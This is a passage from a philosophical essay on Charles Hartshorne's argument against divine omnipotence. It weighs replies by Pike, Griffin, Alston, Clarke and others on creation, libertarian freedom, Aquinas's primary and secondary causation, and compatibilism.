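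Craighead answered that Hartshorne had won by definition, because he treated the real as whatever some mind can know. It does seem possible for something to be true that nobody can observe. For example, all the children in a dormitory can be asleep, though none of them can truthfully say so at the time. Hartshorne also held that a perfect mind must be able to know any possible state of affairs, and that nothing could know total nothingness. But he had also said that perfect knowledge leaves out decisions nobody has made yet. Craighead asked why it could not leave out total nothingness as well.

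This debate matters less than it seems to, because classical theists agree that something exists necessarily, namely God. Hartshorne needed to show that something besides God exists necessarily. In 1971 he claimed this too, on the grounds that "something non-divine exists" is so general that no positive state of affairs could exclude it. But God's existing alone would exclude it, and would be a positive state of affairs, since God would be there to make it true and to know about it. The arguments about swans and observers therefore don't count against it. Hartshorne seems to have seen the difficulty, since he wrote in the same reply that a universe conflicts with "God existing alone (supposing this conceivable)". He still had to prove that God's existing alone is inconceivable.

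Hartshorne gave further reasons in 1990. He wrote that speaking of ideal power implies a contrast with power that is less than ideal. But we can understand a contrast without both sides of it existing. We understand peace by contrast with war, and a world in which nobody had ever fought would still be at peace. He also thought it was absurd to say that a supremely creative being might create nothing, and that saying so did not praise God. This might persuade a believer that God would certainly create, but not that God had to create.

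Hartshorne objects that creation from nothing makes our idea of power useless, because nobody has ever seen anything made that way. "Surely God used my parents, not just nothing," he wrote. A Thomist can agree about the parents and reply that they too exist only because God sustains them. Hartshorne did not find a contradiction in the doctrine, though it may be mysterious.

### Alston's compromise

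Hartshorne tended to present his own theology and Aquinas's as two complete packages. Alston, a former student of his, tried to take some doctrines from each. He began by accepting Hartshorne's argument about God's knowledge, which he thought completely successful. If God knows that this world exists, then it exists, so if God necessarily knew this, the world would exist necessarily. But the world might not have existed, so God might not have had this knowledge, and therefore not everything about God is necessary. Alston accepted that creatures make a difference to God, that God could have been otherwise in some respects, and that, contrary to Aquinas, God is not absolutely simple.

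Alston could not see why any of this requires there to be a world. Perhaps God's having created anything is itself a contingent fact about God. He even thought Hartshorne had helped the doctrine of creation, because Aquinas had struggled to reconcile a free choice to create with a God who has no alternative possibilities. Alston also said that the classical doctrine of omnipotence gives God the power to do anything God wills, not all the power there is, and God may will that there be creatures with some power of their own.

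Alston admitted that creation from nothing is hard to defend if God lives through time, because God would then have existed for an infinite time before creating and would have had no reason to begin at one moment rather than another. His compromise therefore places God outside time. To show how this could make sense, he suggested that a person can take in a twentieth of a second of a bee's flight in a single perception, and that God might take in the whole of time in the same way.

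Hartshorne thought a timeless God could not have chosen whether to create, because "accidents do not happen in eternity". In his view, God might not have created only if the matter was once open, and nothing is ever open for a being outside time. Alston answered that something might have been otherwise if there is a possible world in which it is otherwise, even if it was never undecided. That seems enough to avoid a contradiction, although a timeless choice remains very hard to imagine.

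Hartshorne agreed with Alston that God wills creatures to have freedom, but added that God "had no alternative to willing that there be some free creatures". He gave two reasons. The first, that the idea of not creating at all could occur only to a confused creature, is hardly an argument. The second was that by a "creature" we can consistently mean only a lesser form of the creativity that God has. This is premise 2 again, and even if it is true, it shows only that any creatures there are must have some power, not that there had to be any. Alston's God could have kept a monopoly on power by creating nothing, and Hartshorne did not refute Alston.

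### If only people are free

Hartshorne's argument doesn't need most of these claims. Suppose atoms decide nothing and God could have existed alone, but God did create people, and they have libertarian freedom. By premise 3, nobody else can make their particular decisions for them, so no being makes every decision in our world.

Hartshorne came close to this version in 1990, when he wrote that it is "contradictory to fully determine the free act of another". He mentioned separately that he differed from medieval writers in believing that every single creature is free. Even Pike granted the point about free acts. He cited a 1956 article by the philosopher S. A. Grave, who argued that a man may freely choose to do something but that God cannot bring about that free choice, because then it would not be free. Pike noted that Hartshorne had anticipated this in *The Divine Relativity* and that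 Plantinga also emphasised it. Pike's amended definition of omnipotence allows for this.

So the weaker version does contain a logical contradiction, and Pike's complaint about merely metaphysical principles does not apply to it. But the contradiction comes from combining two ideas, that God fully determines what people do and that people have libertarian freedom. Either might be true without the other. The weaker version does not rule out one being making every decision in a world of stones, or of puppets who think they decide. Luther could accept the whole argument and conclude that people are not free.

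If Joan makes all of Peter's decisions at dinner, Hartshorne's version implies that there is no Peter, while the weaker version implies only that he is not free. Peter still exists in the weaker version, and he tastes the fish and perhaps enjoys it. Most people will find the weaker version easier to believe, and it deals with the patient under anaesthetic without any theory about cells.

With the weaker version, Hartshorne loses his explanation of disease and animal suffering. If tumours and viruses decide nothing, God could have controlled them completely, and it is no longer absurd for a patient to ask why God gave her cancer. Hartshorne would also object that it is arbitrary to stop at human beings when chimpanzees are so much like us. But one could include chimpanzees without including atoms. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, for example, held that minds cause things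 but physical objects do not.

It also has to assume that people have libertarian freedom. Hartshorne argued that nobody can use determinism in deciding what to do. If a woman is choosing between two jobs, it doesn't help her to hear that earlier causes have already fixed her choice, because she still has to choose. She can say afterwards that they had fixed it, but by then she has already chosen. This is true, but determinism could be useless to her and still be correct. Strict physical laws governing everything in her brain would leave her no libertarian freedom, while statistical laws would at least leave room for it. Still, far more people believe that a woman could have taken the other job than believe that an atom decides anything. Many of them also believe that God decides everything that happens, and they cannot keep both beliefs unless one decision can belong wholly to two agents.

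## Could a being be able to determine everything and not use that power?

Many believers would say that God could decide everything that happens but usually lets people decide for themselves. This God has no monopoly on power, so Hartshorne's argument may not apply. Pike thought this was roughly what theologians had meant by omnipotence, and in 1982 he made the most detailed attack on Hartshorne and Griffin for overlooking it.

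Pike's complaint that power is not like marbles can be answered by saying that people can share an ability but not a decision. But this answer also helps Pike. If each decision has only one owner, and God leaves it to Pike's son whether to break a glass, then the son owns that decision and God keeps only the ability to interfere.

### Power by permission

On the standard view of omnipotence, creatures have power, but they can use it only because God refrains from stopping them. For example, Pike can break the glass on his desk only if God does not keep it intact. He found the same idea in Augustine, who wrote that nothing happens against God's will without God's permission, and that God could easily refuse it.

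In a later paper, Pike compared this to a driving lesson, an example that *Three Types of Divine Power* retells. Bailey is learning to drive in a car with dual controls, and his instructor, Arthur, can take over at any moment. While Arthur keeps his hands in his lap, Bailey is the one driving. When Bailey turns left, he does it himself, although Arthur could have prevented it.

Griffin doubted that this view was standard, since Luther and Calvin had both rejected the idea of a power that God leaves unused. He also took the classical theists' description of God as "pure act" to mean that God has no unused power. This second point is less convincing, because Aquinas used the term to mean that God is already everything God could be, and he still taught that God could do things that God does not do. Whether or not the view was standard, many believers in free will now hold something like it,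 so it matters whether Hartshorne's argument applies to it.

### Does being determinable mean being powerless?

In 1976 Griffin attacked an assumption he called Premise X, that other beings could completely determine a being's condition, including everything it does. The standard view requires Premise X, because it holds that God, a being other than Peter, could determine Peter's every act. Griffin argued that Peter would then have no power over himself or anyone else. If all creatures were like Peter, God would have all the power there is, even on the standard view.

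Pike answered that being determinable is not the same as being powerless. A father who could hold his daughter's arm still might let her move it herself. Or he might relax and let her lift his arm, although he could lift it himself. She then determines where his arm goes, and he has a power that he isn't using. Pike thought Griffin had confused having a power with exercising it.

Griffin replied that neither example came close to complete determination. To determine everything the father did, the daughter would have to control his muscles, his blood vessels and even their molecules. More importantly, the father chose to relax, and Griffin had mainly been talking about choosing. Even if the father leaves his arm alone, he can't avoid choosing whether to move it. Similarly, it is easy to hold a child's arm still, but much harder to make her not want to move it.

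Griffin then imagined a father who really could control all his daughter's desires, feelings and decisions, and could switch this control on and off. While it was on, we would not say that she had any power of her own. Griffin thought we should hesitate to say she had any even while it was off, because she would only have "bestowed or loaned power". All the power in the relationship would essentially belong to her father.

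Griffin was right that Pike's examples are too weak, but his point about loans is also weak. If a woman borrows her neighbour's car, he can ask for it back, but until he does she is the one driving. If the father's control is off and his daughter decides to paint the fence green, nobody else has made that decision. She might reasonably hate living on these terms, but Hartshorne's argument was about who makes the decisions, and she makes her own while the control is off. Griffin himself allowed that the dispute on this point "may be finally semantic", since by "power of our own" he had never meant a power that somebody else could switch off.

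Griffin also argued from experience. He held that a phrase has meaning only if something in our experience gives it one, and that nobody has ever experienced an actual being without power. Pike objected that nobody has seen a geometrical point either, but we can get the idea of one by imagining smaller and smaller circles. He suggested that we might reach the idea of a powerless thing in the same way, starting with a wave strong enough to carry his surfboard, moving to the touch of his eight-year-old daughter's hand on his shoulder, and continuing down to no power at all. Griffin answered that this method can't take us from possibilities to actual things.

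The philosopher David Basinger gave a more direct example in *Process Theism Versus Free-Will Theism* (1991). He once stepped onto a thin piece of plywood and fell six feet to the ground. He had some control over how he reacted, but none over the fall. He has also never seen anything without a central nervous system make a choice, as his cat does when she looks at her food and walks away. So he thinks he knows well enough what it would be for a thing to have no power over itself. Griffin could reply that Basinger was still deciding something during the fall. But we can imagine the fall without the reaction, as we do when we think of a falling stone, and this seems enough to give "no power over itself" a meaning.

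### Trying as hard as you can

Pike thought his opponents could have made a better argument, so he constructed one for them. It depends on what he called Principle P: if someone makes every effort they can to do a thing and fails, they do not have the power to do it. Applied to God and Peter, the argument runs like this:

1. On the standard view, God could determine everything Peter does, even while Peter was trying as hard as he could to determine it himself.
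2. Suppose God did this. Peter would then try to determine what he did, and fail every time.
3. By Principle P, Peter would have no power to determine anything he did.
4. But every actual being must have some power of this kind, so Peter would not be an actual being.
5. So it is impossible for God to determine everything that an actual being does.
6. Nobody can have a power that it would be impossible to use, so God does not have this one, even as a power kept in reserve.

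Step 6 matters most because it lets Hartshorne's argument apply to the standard view, on which God could determine everything but chooses not to. A pianist who never plays may still be able to play, but nobody has an unused ability to draw a round square, because drawing one is impossible. So if it is strictly impossible for one being to make all of Peter's decisions, God cannot be generously declining to make them.

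Pike agreed that the argument was valid, but he rejected step 4, for reasons that concern what an actual being is, and he also rejected Principle P. Suppose he is trying as hard as he can to raise his arm, and someone much stronger is holding it down. Pike, who called power "tenacious," thought it was better to say that he has the power to raise it but can't use it at the moment than to say that he lacks the power. Unlike a dead man's arm or a rag doll's, his would go up if the other person let go. Likewise, Pike thought, a creature that God has overpowered still has some power if it could determine its own acts once God stopped.

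This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "power". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defines power as ability plus opportunity. So the man whose arm is pinned still has the ability to raise it but has temporarily lost the power, as Principle P implies. The same article denies that a being would be omnipotent if circumstances prevented it from using its great abilities. If this standard also applies to creatures, Peter has no power while God controls him.

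The larger problem is that a pinned arm is a poor model of a determined decision. The man on the floor can still decide to push harder, swear, bite or give up. The stronger person has determined very little besides the position of his arm. If God determined all of the man's decisions, God would also determine whether he pushed and whether he minded, so he could not be struggling against God. Griffin likewise replied that any effort the man makes is one of his activities, so if God determines all his activities, he makes no effort of his own. Griffin therefore thought that step 1 contradicted itself even before Principle P was applied.

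Pike's later examples have the same weakness. His 1984 paper, which *Three Types of Divine Power* discusses, compares God's power to two electrical circuits. In one circuit, which Pike thought resembled Calvin's view, Arthur alone controls a light bulb, and Bailey has a switch that makes no difference. In the other, Arthur has two switches. One lights the bulb directly, and the other connects Bailey's switch so that Bailey controls the light. Arthur gives up nothing by sharing control, since he can take it back whenever he likes.

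*Three Types of Divine Power* objects that Arthur could disconnect Bailey permanently, and the second circuit would then work just like the first. This shows only that Arthur could regain his monopoly, not that he has one now. A better objection is that Pike left out whatever gives Bailey the power to work his switch. Even in the circuit meant to represent Calvin's view, Bailey decides when to flip his switch, although nothing happens when he does. Pike showed how two agents can share control over a result, but Calvin's God also determines what Bailey does with his finger. Pike admitted that a driving instructor, unlike God, cannot control his student's desires.

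A closer model would be a device in the man's brain that makes him decide to leave his arm where it is. He would feel no resistance, and could probably give a reason for his decision if asked. But if the device were off, he would decide for himself. In that sense he keeps his ability to decide while it is running, much as a woman who speaks French keeps that ability while she is asleep. So Pike seems to be right that someone can keep an ability while being completely controlled, even though the example of the pinned arm doesn't show it.

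Hartshorne's premise was that to be actual, a being must decide something, not just be able to. Griffin thought that an individual simply is its activity, so no underlying "substance" would be left waiting to use its own power "once God quit butting in". Pike, by contrast, thought of a person as something that acts but can go on existing without acting. If Griffin is right, the standard view that God could determine everything is incoherent, whether or not God uses that power.

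The weaker version of Hartshorne's argument, which assumes only that people have libertarian freedom, gives a different result. On this version, God could not determine Peter's free acts but could replace them with unfree ones. So the weaker version does not rule out a God who could take away people's freedom and chooses not to.

### Some decisions but not others

Pike pointed out that even if Griffin had refuted the standard view, it would not follow that God can only influence creatures. God might be able to completely determine some of each creature's acts but not all of them, for example a man's walking but not his talking. Pike called this the selective view.

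Suppose Peter loses his temper at dinner and gets up to hit the waiter. On the selective view, God could determine that Peter walks out instead, and leave him to decide what he shouts on the way. Peter still decides something, so he still counts as an actual being. Nobody else makes Peter's own decisions, and God has not made every decision in the world. All of Hartshorne's premises are true in this story, but God has done far more than influence Peter.

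Hartshorne and Griffin inferred too quickly that because nobody can make all the decisions, nobody can take over any of them. If every child at a party has to go home with a prize, one child can't win all the prizes, but he may be able to win any given one. This matters for the problem of evil because God would only have to determine a few movements of a few people's hands to prevent murders. Pike said that Griffin would have to show that the acts God can determine never include evil ones, and Pike did not see how anyone could show that.

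Process theists can narrow this gap. If every moment of Peter's experience decides something, God could not completely take over even one minute of his walk. Walking also involves many cells, each with a little power of its own. But each moment may decide very little. God might let each moment settle how keenly Peter feels the cold and still get him safely out of the restaurant. To close the gap, Hartshorne would have to show that what God leaves open always includes what we most care about, such as whether Peter hits anyone.

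People often determine some of each other's movements, for instance when the police hold a man's arms. Basinger argued in 1988 that a God who could use force as well as persuasion would be greater than one who could only persuade. Griffin replied in his 1991 book *Evil Revisited*. *Three Types of Divine Power* reports his argument that people can restrain each other because they have bodies, or tools that extend their bodies. The God of process theism is embodied in the universe as a whole and has no separate body with which to restrain anyone.

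This explains why humans can do something that the God of process theism can't. It is less useful against the selective view, because people who believe in an omnipotent God have never thought that God needs hands to stop a punch. Griffin thought they were picturing God as an invisible Superman, which may be crude but isn't contradictory.

### A God who holds back

Free-will theists believe that God gave people libertarian freedom. Hasker (2000), in *The Problem of Evil in Process Theism and Classical Free Will Theism*, writes that God keeps the power to "overrule" what creatures do but mostly refrains from using it, out of generosity. According to Basinger, process theists make the metaphysical claim that God cannot control events alone, while free-will theists make the moral claim that God can do so but has decided, as a general rule, not to.

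Hasker asks his readers to imagine that they are about to have their first child and can choose between two kinds. One child would automatically do and be exactly what they wanted, without ever feeling constrained. The other would be an ordinary child, who might defy them and would almost certainly cause them pain. Hasker hopes many readers would choose the ordinary child, and expects nearly all process theists to do so.

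Griffin (2000), in *Traditional Free Will Theodicy and Process Theodicy*, replied that only God would notice the difference between real freedom and a perfect imitation, and that people who merely thought they were free could enjoy everything we enjoy, even "the smug satisfaction" of complimenting themselves on their virtue. Hasker considered such deception unworthy of God, and asked why God shouldn't also give us the illusion of knowledge or of love. Without claiming that the deception would be innocent, Griffin said that a God who could have chosen it had to choose between deceiving people and letting them suffer terribly, a choice the God of process theism never faced.

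Hasker's example gives a good reason for wanting a child with a will of its own, but it doesn't explain why a loving parent would stand by while that child killed someone. Suppose that in Pike's driving lesson, Bailey isn't paying attention, misses a stop sign and is about to hit a school bus full of children. Arthur takes over and stops the car. If he had sat still, we would have held him jointly responsible for the deaths, although Bailey was driving. A God who could determine everything could always intervene as Arthur did, and so would share responsibility for the harm when he didn't.

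Griffin suggested that God could override human freedom occasionally, when something especially horrible was about to happen. The people concerned would not really be free in those moments, and perhaps not fully human, but he called this "a small price to pay". In effect, he was asking why the free-will theist's God does not use the power selectively.

Basinger and his brother Randall had suggested three answers. God may already intervene as often as human freedom allows. Critics may not realise how hard it is to show that a world with more interventions would contain more good overall. Or God may respect people too much to override the most important decisions in their lives, even when others suffer as a result. Basinger admits that these answers are defensive and that many people will find them unconvincing. The process theist's answer, that God could not have done more, follows much more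 naturally from the rest of process theism. Basinger still prefers free-will theism because he finds it hard to believe that everything in the world has some power to determine itself. That seems a reasonable way to decide, since a theory of power is not true just because it would excuse God.

Hasker adds that process theists can't excuse God completely either. On their view, God coaxed the world towards creatures as dangerous as human beings and could have left it simpler. Griffin agreed, and had said so in 1976. But he believed that creatures capable of great good are necessarily capable of great harm, so God could not have had the good without risking the harm. Someone who thinks that only logic limits God's power can't easily make this argument.

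The Basinger brothers argued in *Divine Omnipotence* (1981) that the two sides are closer than they look, since a classical theist who believes in free beings also has to admit that God cannot control what they freely do. Keller (1982), in *The Basingers on Divine Omnipotence*, accepted this for the sake of argument and asked what would follow if classical theists also agreed that everything that exists is partly self-creative. They would then have to say that God cannot create anything without limiting God's own power. Keller wondered whether classical omnipotence would then remain in anything but name.

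Keller's suggestion falls between Hasker's view and Hartshorne's. Hasker's God lets creatures make their own decisions and can take back control at any time. In Keller's suggestion, God could choose not to create any creatures, but once they existed, God could not take over all their decisions. God's power would then be limited by God's own choice, which would also be consistent with Hartshorne's argument about any world that exists. Hartshorne would not allow God even the choice of whether to create, because he thought God always has some world.

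Keller also thought that the history of the universe favoured process theism. Billions of years passed before there was any life. A God who could simply have produced living things had no obvious reason to wait, whereas a God who works by persuasion would have needed the time. The delay is harder to explain for those who think that the universe exists mainly for the moral growth of human beings than for those who think that God might also care about other things, such as stars.

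In a later book, Keller argued that there are no good grounds for believing that God is all-powerful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people could defend the traditional idea of omnipotence only by appealing to metaphysical theories or intuitions that are no better established than omnipotence itself. This charge is easier to defend than Hartshorne's, but it is also much weaker, since an idea can lack support and still make perfect sense.

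Some process theists have moved towards free-will theism. *Conflicting Process Theodicies* (Edwards 2019) compares Griffin, who believed that God never had the power to prevent evil, with the theologian Philip Clayton, who believes that God originally had this power and limits it voluntarily. Clayton and his co-author Steven Knapp defend God's restraint with the "no-not-once" principle: if God stepped in even once to prevent innocent suffering, God would be obliged to do so every time. One objection is that a lifeguard who reasoned like this would let everyone drown. Clayton and Knapp can reply that a lifeguard's rescues do not disturb the laws of nature, whereas constant miracles would leave people without the regular world they need to act responsibly.

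Griffin had already answered a similar argument from the philosopher John Hick, who thought that if God began by preventing the worst evils, there would be nowhere to stop. Griffin pointed out that human parents find a balance between overprotecting their children and exposing them to so much danger that they may not survive. He thought a perfectly wise God should be able to find one too.

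## Can one act be wholly God's decision and wholly the creature's?

Aquinas taught that God causes everything people do, including their free choices, and that these choices are still entirely their own. Free-will theists believe instead that God has to hold back if people are to make their own decisions. If Aquinas was right, premise 3 of Hartshorne's argument, that only one agent can make a particular decision, is false. God could decide that Peter will have the fish without taking the decision away from Peter.

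### Two causes of the same thing

Aquinas thought that creatures depend on God for as long as they exist. He thought they are like a room that stays bright only while light is coming in, rather than a house that stays up after the builder has gone home because its stones are solid. In *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he extended this to what creatures can do. God gave fire the power to heat things and keeps causing that power, and if God stopped, all activity would stop.

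Aquinas argued at length against the occasionalist view that God does the heating and the fire does nothing. He reasoned that if God did everything alone, it should make no difference whether a flame or a snowball touched the cotton. Nobody could learn what things are like from what they do, so natural science would be impossible. He also thought that being able to pass one's perfection on to others is a sign of great perfection, so people who belittle the power of creatures belittle God's power too. Hartshorne made much the same complaint about Aquinas's own tradition.

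So God and the fire both heat the cotton. Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, call God the primary cause and the fire a secondary cause. Aquinas considered an objection very close to Hartshorne's, that if God produces the whole effect, nothing is left for the creature to produce. He replied that God and the creature each produce the whole effect, not a part of it, but in different ways, just as we can credit a whole piece of work to both the workman and his tool.

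The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Hartshorne's view with the example of a flute. The music needs both the flute and the musician, and even if it is wholly the result of the two together, it doesn't follow that it is wholly the result of each. This is correct if "wholly" means "without any help", but Aquinas can mean that every note comes from both the flute and the musician.

The flute example shows that two causes can each produce the whole of something, but only the player chooses the notes. Premise 3 is about decisions, so Aquinas needed to show that a creature can be God's instrument and still decide.

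Aquinas thought that people are very different from tools. A sheep that sees a wolf runs away by instinct. A person compares the options, and reasoning about what to do in a particular case can go either way. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas called this free judgement. He then considered the objection that whatever is free causes its own movement, so people cannot be free if God moves their wills. He answered that a free agent must move itself but need not be the first cause of its own movement. When God moves a stone, it still moves as stones do, and when God moves a will, it still moves voluntarily. Aquinas called God "the cause of this very thing in them", meaning that God causes each to move in its own way.

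On this account, Peter's freedom is part of what God causes. God causes there to be a Peter who reads the menu, thinks it over and freely chooses the fish. God does not push him towards the fish against his inclination.

### Could Peter have had the chicken?

Aquinas also held that such a choice is contingent, meaning that it did not have to happen. In another chapter of the *Summa Contra Gentiles* (in the English version, *Of God and His Creatures*), he explains that we call an effect necessary or contingent because of its nearest cause, not its remote ones. The nearest cause of Peter's order is his will, which can choose fish or chicken, so the order is contingent even though God's providence includes it.

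Hartshorne would not have accepted this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection with dice. Anyone who rolls a pair of fair dice causes a contingent result, but if someone loads them so that they have to come up seven, the seven isn't contingent. A Thomist can reply that God leaves the dice perfectly fair and still ensures that they come up seven. But then "contingent" describes the kind of dice, not whether the result was open, and a decision in Hartshorne's sense settles something that was open until then.

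One way to test Aquinas's account is to ask whether Peter could have chosen chicken while God was causing him to choose fish. If he could, then God's causing did not fix the choice, and Peter settled it. If he couldn't, God settled it. Thomists may object that God acts outside time, so nothing was settled before Peter chose. But it still matters whether Peter chose the fish because God caused him to, or whether God's power resulted in that choice because Peter used it that way. Thomists have disagreed about this for centuries.

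### A Thomist who agrees with premise 3

Clarke (1990), in *Charles Hartshorne's Philosophy of God*, defended Aquinas by saying that Peter settles it. W. Norris Clarke, a Jesuit philosopher who admired Hartshorne and had learned from him, thought Hartshorne had misunderstood what Aquinas meant by omnipotence. Hartshorne seemed to think it meant that God is the source of all power and also keeps it all. Clarke agreed that such a God would turn creatures into robots or puppets. According to Clarke, Aquinas meant that God is the source of all power and can bring into being anything that involves no contradiction. God shares this power generously and does not use it to determine everyone's actions.

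Clarke explained free choice by saying that God has made the human will so that it always wants what is good, and nobody can choose to want otherwise. But no dish on a menu is simply the good itself. Fish is good in some ways and chicken in others, so the general desire for good doesn't settle which one a person chooses. Clarke quoted Aquinas as saying that "man determines himself by his reason to will this or that". God supplies power that is "not yet determined in detail", and the creature directs it, as a sailor steers a boat that gets all its movement from the wind.

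This is a coherent way for two causes not to compete, but it does not make the decision both God's and Peter's. God provides the power to decide, and Peter makes the decision. Clarke, Hartshorne's best-informed Thomist critic, even wrote that no being, not even God, can do the act of another being. That is very nearly premise 3, so Clarke agreed with Hartshorne on the point that Aquinas was supposed to refute.

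In his reply, Hartshorne noted how close he and Clarke were, and asked more than once how much of their disagreement was only about words. But he did not think Clarke had got his view from Aquinas. If Aquinas was trying to say what Hartshorne said about freedom and divine power, Hartshorne thought, Aquinas had not done "a good job at that point".

Hartshorne's suspicion has some support. According to the rest of the passage Clarke quoted, God sometimes moves people to will one definite thing, as when God gives them grace, and Clarke's explanation does not cover those cases. Oomen (2018), in *God's Power and Almightiness in Whitehead's Thought*, also reports that for Aquinas, God could bring about without creatures whatever they normally bring about. Clarke could accept that God can produce the same results without creatures, but not that God can perform their acts. For example, God could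 make cotton burn without a fire, but then no fire would be burning it. Clarke said that God's omnipotence does not include sneezing or drinking beer.

Other Thomists thought that God settles the choice. Domingo Bañez, a sixteenth-century Dominican, held that God predetermines every action, and his followers add that God causes our free actions to be free. Clarke was not sure he could make sense of this and found it "more like a verbal decree than an explanation". He denied that Aquinas taught it, and said that most Thomists, including all the Jesuits, reject it. Clarke was not neutral, since he was a Jesuit himself and Jesuits and Dominicans had been quarrelling over the matter since Bañez's day. Still, he knew Aquinas well and found Bañez's view as baffling as Hartshorne did.

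### Where do creatures get their power?

Clarke objected that Hartshorne's God influences creatures but does not give them their existence or their power to act, which they get from earlier creatures. Each creature therefore exists only if an earlier one did, and so on for ever. Clarke argued that a series made up entirely of such conditions never explains why anything in it actually exists, so something must exist unconditionally and support the rest. Hartshorne's God does exist unconditionally, but according to Clarke this God does not support the existence of anything else. The creature's own contribution to what it does seems to come "from nowhere".

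Clarke had already made a similar complaint about Whitehead. He argued in *Metaphysical Difficulties in Process Theology* that rejecting creation from nothing means going back to an older, Platonic picture in which God works on a world that does not get all its being from God.

Hartshorne replied that nothing would be possible without God, and that every state of a creature, however far back, came after some state of God. He had no strong objection to calling God the ultimate source of all power, but had avoided the word because people who used it tended to forget that causing is "not handing out something already there". He also denied that creatures are entirely self-caused. Plato called the soul self-moved, and Hartshorne agreed but added that other things move it too.

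This doesn't fully answer Clarke, who wanted to know what makes a creature actual, because Hartshorne explained only why it needs God in order to be possible. But Clarke has a similar difficulty if God supplies power that is not determined in detail and Peter steers it towards the fish. If God also fixed the steering, Clarke's view becomes Bañez's. If God didn't, something in the world does not come from God in every detail, which is what Clarke objected to in Hartshorne. Clarke would probably answer that Peter's ability to steer comes from God and his use of it comes from Peter, but Hartshorne could say the same.

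Clarke wondered why Hartshorne didn't add to his system that God gives creatures their being and power. He thought Hartshorne would have a good reason not to if a creature were nothing more than its own act, because God could then give Peter his being only by doing Peter's act for him, which Clarke thought impossible. Griffin held that an individual is its activity, but Clarke rejected that view and did not think Hartshorne needed it. In any case, Clarke's complaint doesn't damage premise 3, because it is about the source of power. A woman may get all her money from her father and still be the only person who decides how to spend it.

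### What is left to decide?

The stricter view therefore poses the real challenge to premise 3. Suppose God has settled that Peter will order the fish, along with the exact time, his tone of voice, his reason for choosing it and the brief regret he will feel afterward. God has also settled that Peter will do all this freely. Hartshorne called this "double-talk" and asked what was left of the creature's freedom. He considered the possibility that creatures' decisions merely duplicate their portions of one divine decision. A duplicate would not settle anything, because God's decision would already have settled it.

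A follower of Bañez can reply that Peter still contributes something, because he, not God, orders the fish or regrets the chicken. This is a fair point about whose act it is, but Hartshorne was asking who settled what the act would be. To answer him, one would have to describe an agent who still decides even though someone else has settled his every act. Philosophers have proposed several models, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in each of them either nobody has fully determined the agent's decisions or the agent is not an actual individual.

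A puppet is the easiest case because it wants nothing and considers nothing. Hartshorne would say that, like a chess piece, it is only a collection of molecules. Even so, the puppeteer doesn't control it completely, because strings swing and joints stick. Hartshorne accused theologians of admiring a God who rules over "puppets who are permitted to think they make decisions", but creatures that can think are much more than puppets.

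An android is a harder case. Programmers usually write general instructions, and someone who writes a chess program doesn't choose its moves. But we can imagine a programmer who knows everything the android will ever meet and writes each line to produce one particular series of acts. Nothing would then be left open, and by the terms of the dilemma the android could not be an individual. That may be true, but Hartshorne's reason would be premise 2, that an individual always settles something for itself, so the android gives the argument no independent support. The example will not persuade someone who thinks such an android could feel pain or change its mind.

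The hypnotised man who opened a window on a cold day is certainly an individual, but the hypnotist had apparently not determined the timing, the movements or the man's reasons. Hartshorne thought that these details "were the real decisions". He doubted whether the hypnotist had even ensured that the man would open the window, since there may have been a slight chance that he would stay in his chair.

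It seems odd to say that the real decision was how to move an arm, when most people would want to know why the man opened the window at all. His reasons are a better example, since he had to invent them. But we can imagine a more powerful hypnotist who also supplied the reasons, then the timing, then the movements. Words could never specify all of that, but a hypnotist with some other way of controlling the man would be very much like the programmer.

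Dream figures fail for the opposite reason. A man may dream that his sister is shouting at him and be surprised by what she says, but nobody in the dream is shouting, and no one ceases to exist when he wakes up. The dreamer is also a poor model for God, because he usually doesn't decide what he dreams.

### Shakespeare and Iago

The most interesting model compares the creature to a character in a story. The theologian James Ross used it to defend God's goodness, arguing that if Shakespeare was not wicked in creating Iago, the villain of *Othello*, then God was not wicked in creating Hitler. Hartshorne called this absurd and wrote, "If only Hitler had been but an image!" Iago, he argued, was only the image of a wicked person and never did anything wicked.

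This is a strong reply to Ross's argument about evil, since Iago has no real victims. But the model can also help explain how two causes might not compete. We can say that Iago ruins Othello because Othello promoted somebody else over Iago, or because Shakespeare needed a villain. Each answer can be complete in its own way, with no gap for the other to fill. Shakespeare doesn't appear on stage and force Iago to act. Perhaps God and Peter are related like this, except that God can make characters who really exist.

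Hartshorne could object that the comparison with an author fails because fictional characters don't exist. An author can settle everything about a character, although Shakespeare left some things about Iago unsettled, such as what he had for breakfast. It doesn't follow that anyone could settle everything about a real person. The comparison also suggests that two agents can share in explaining an act more easily than in deciding it. Shakespeare could have made Iago repent in the last act, but Iago could not have repented given the play that Shakespeare wrote. So in Hartshorne's sense of "decide", Shakespeare decided what Iago would do and Iago decided nothing, however good his reasons were.

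Hartshorne concluded, "There is no analogy that unambiguously supports determinism." He seems to be right about these five analogies. But a Thomist will not be surprised that nothing else resembles the relation between creatures and their creator, because only God creates from nothing. The lack of an analogy is a serious weakness in the stricter view, but it doesn't show that the view is contradictory.

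### Reasons of one's own

The story of Iago suggests a simpler objection to Hartshorne. Perhaps people decide what they do as long as they act for their own reasons, even if someone else has settled what they do. This view, compatibilism, does not depend on any theory about God.

Suppose everything that happened up to eight o'clock made it certain that Peter would order the fish. He still read the menu, remembered yesterday's steak, thought about the price, and noticed that the fish came with the potatoes he likes. Nobody threatened or tricked him. Unlike a man with a compulsion, he would have ordered something else if the fish had cost twice as much, and Joan could have talked him out of it by mentioning the smell. It seems perverse to say that Peter didn't decide, when his thinking about the menu produced the order.

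Compatibilists can add that Hartshorne's kind of freedom would not give Peter any more control. If he could have ordered the chicken with everything exactly the same, including all his thoughts and preferences, then nothing about him explains why he ordered the fish, and his choice begins to look like luck. A person seems to have more control over his choices when his reasons reliably produce them than when his reasons leave them open until the end.

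This also supports Aquinas's position, or at least Bañez's. Aquinas held that freedom depends on reason comparing one option with another, and he denied that a free cause must be the first cause. If God brings about Peter's choice through Peter's own comparison of the options, then Peter meets the compatibilist's conditions for freedom.

Hartshorne objected to the compatibilist view that a man is free if his character and situation determine what he does. On that view, the man's character as a child and his surroundings determined his character as an adult, and the causes go back further, to the infant, the fetus and the fertilised egg. "What kind of freedom is that?" Hartshorne asked. He thought the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who did not believe in freedom, was more honest than the compatibilists. He thought that anyone who accepts determinism and goes on talking about freedom is engaging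 in "double-talk", as Aquinas had.

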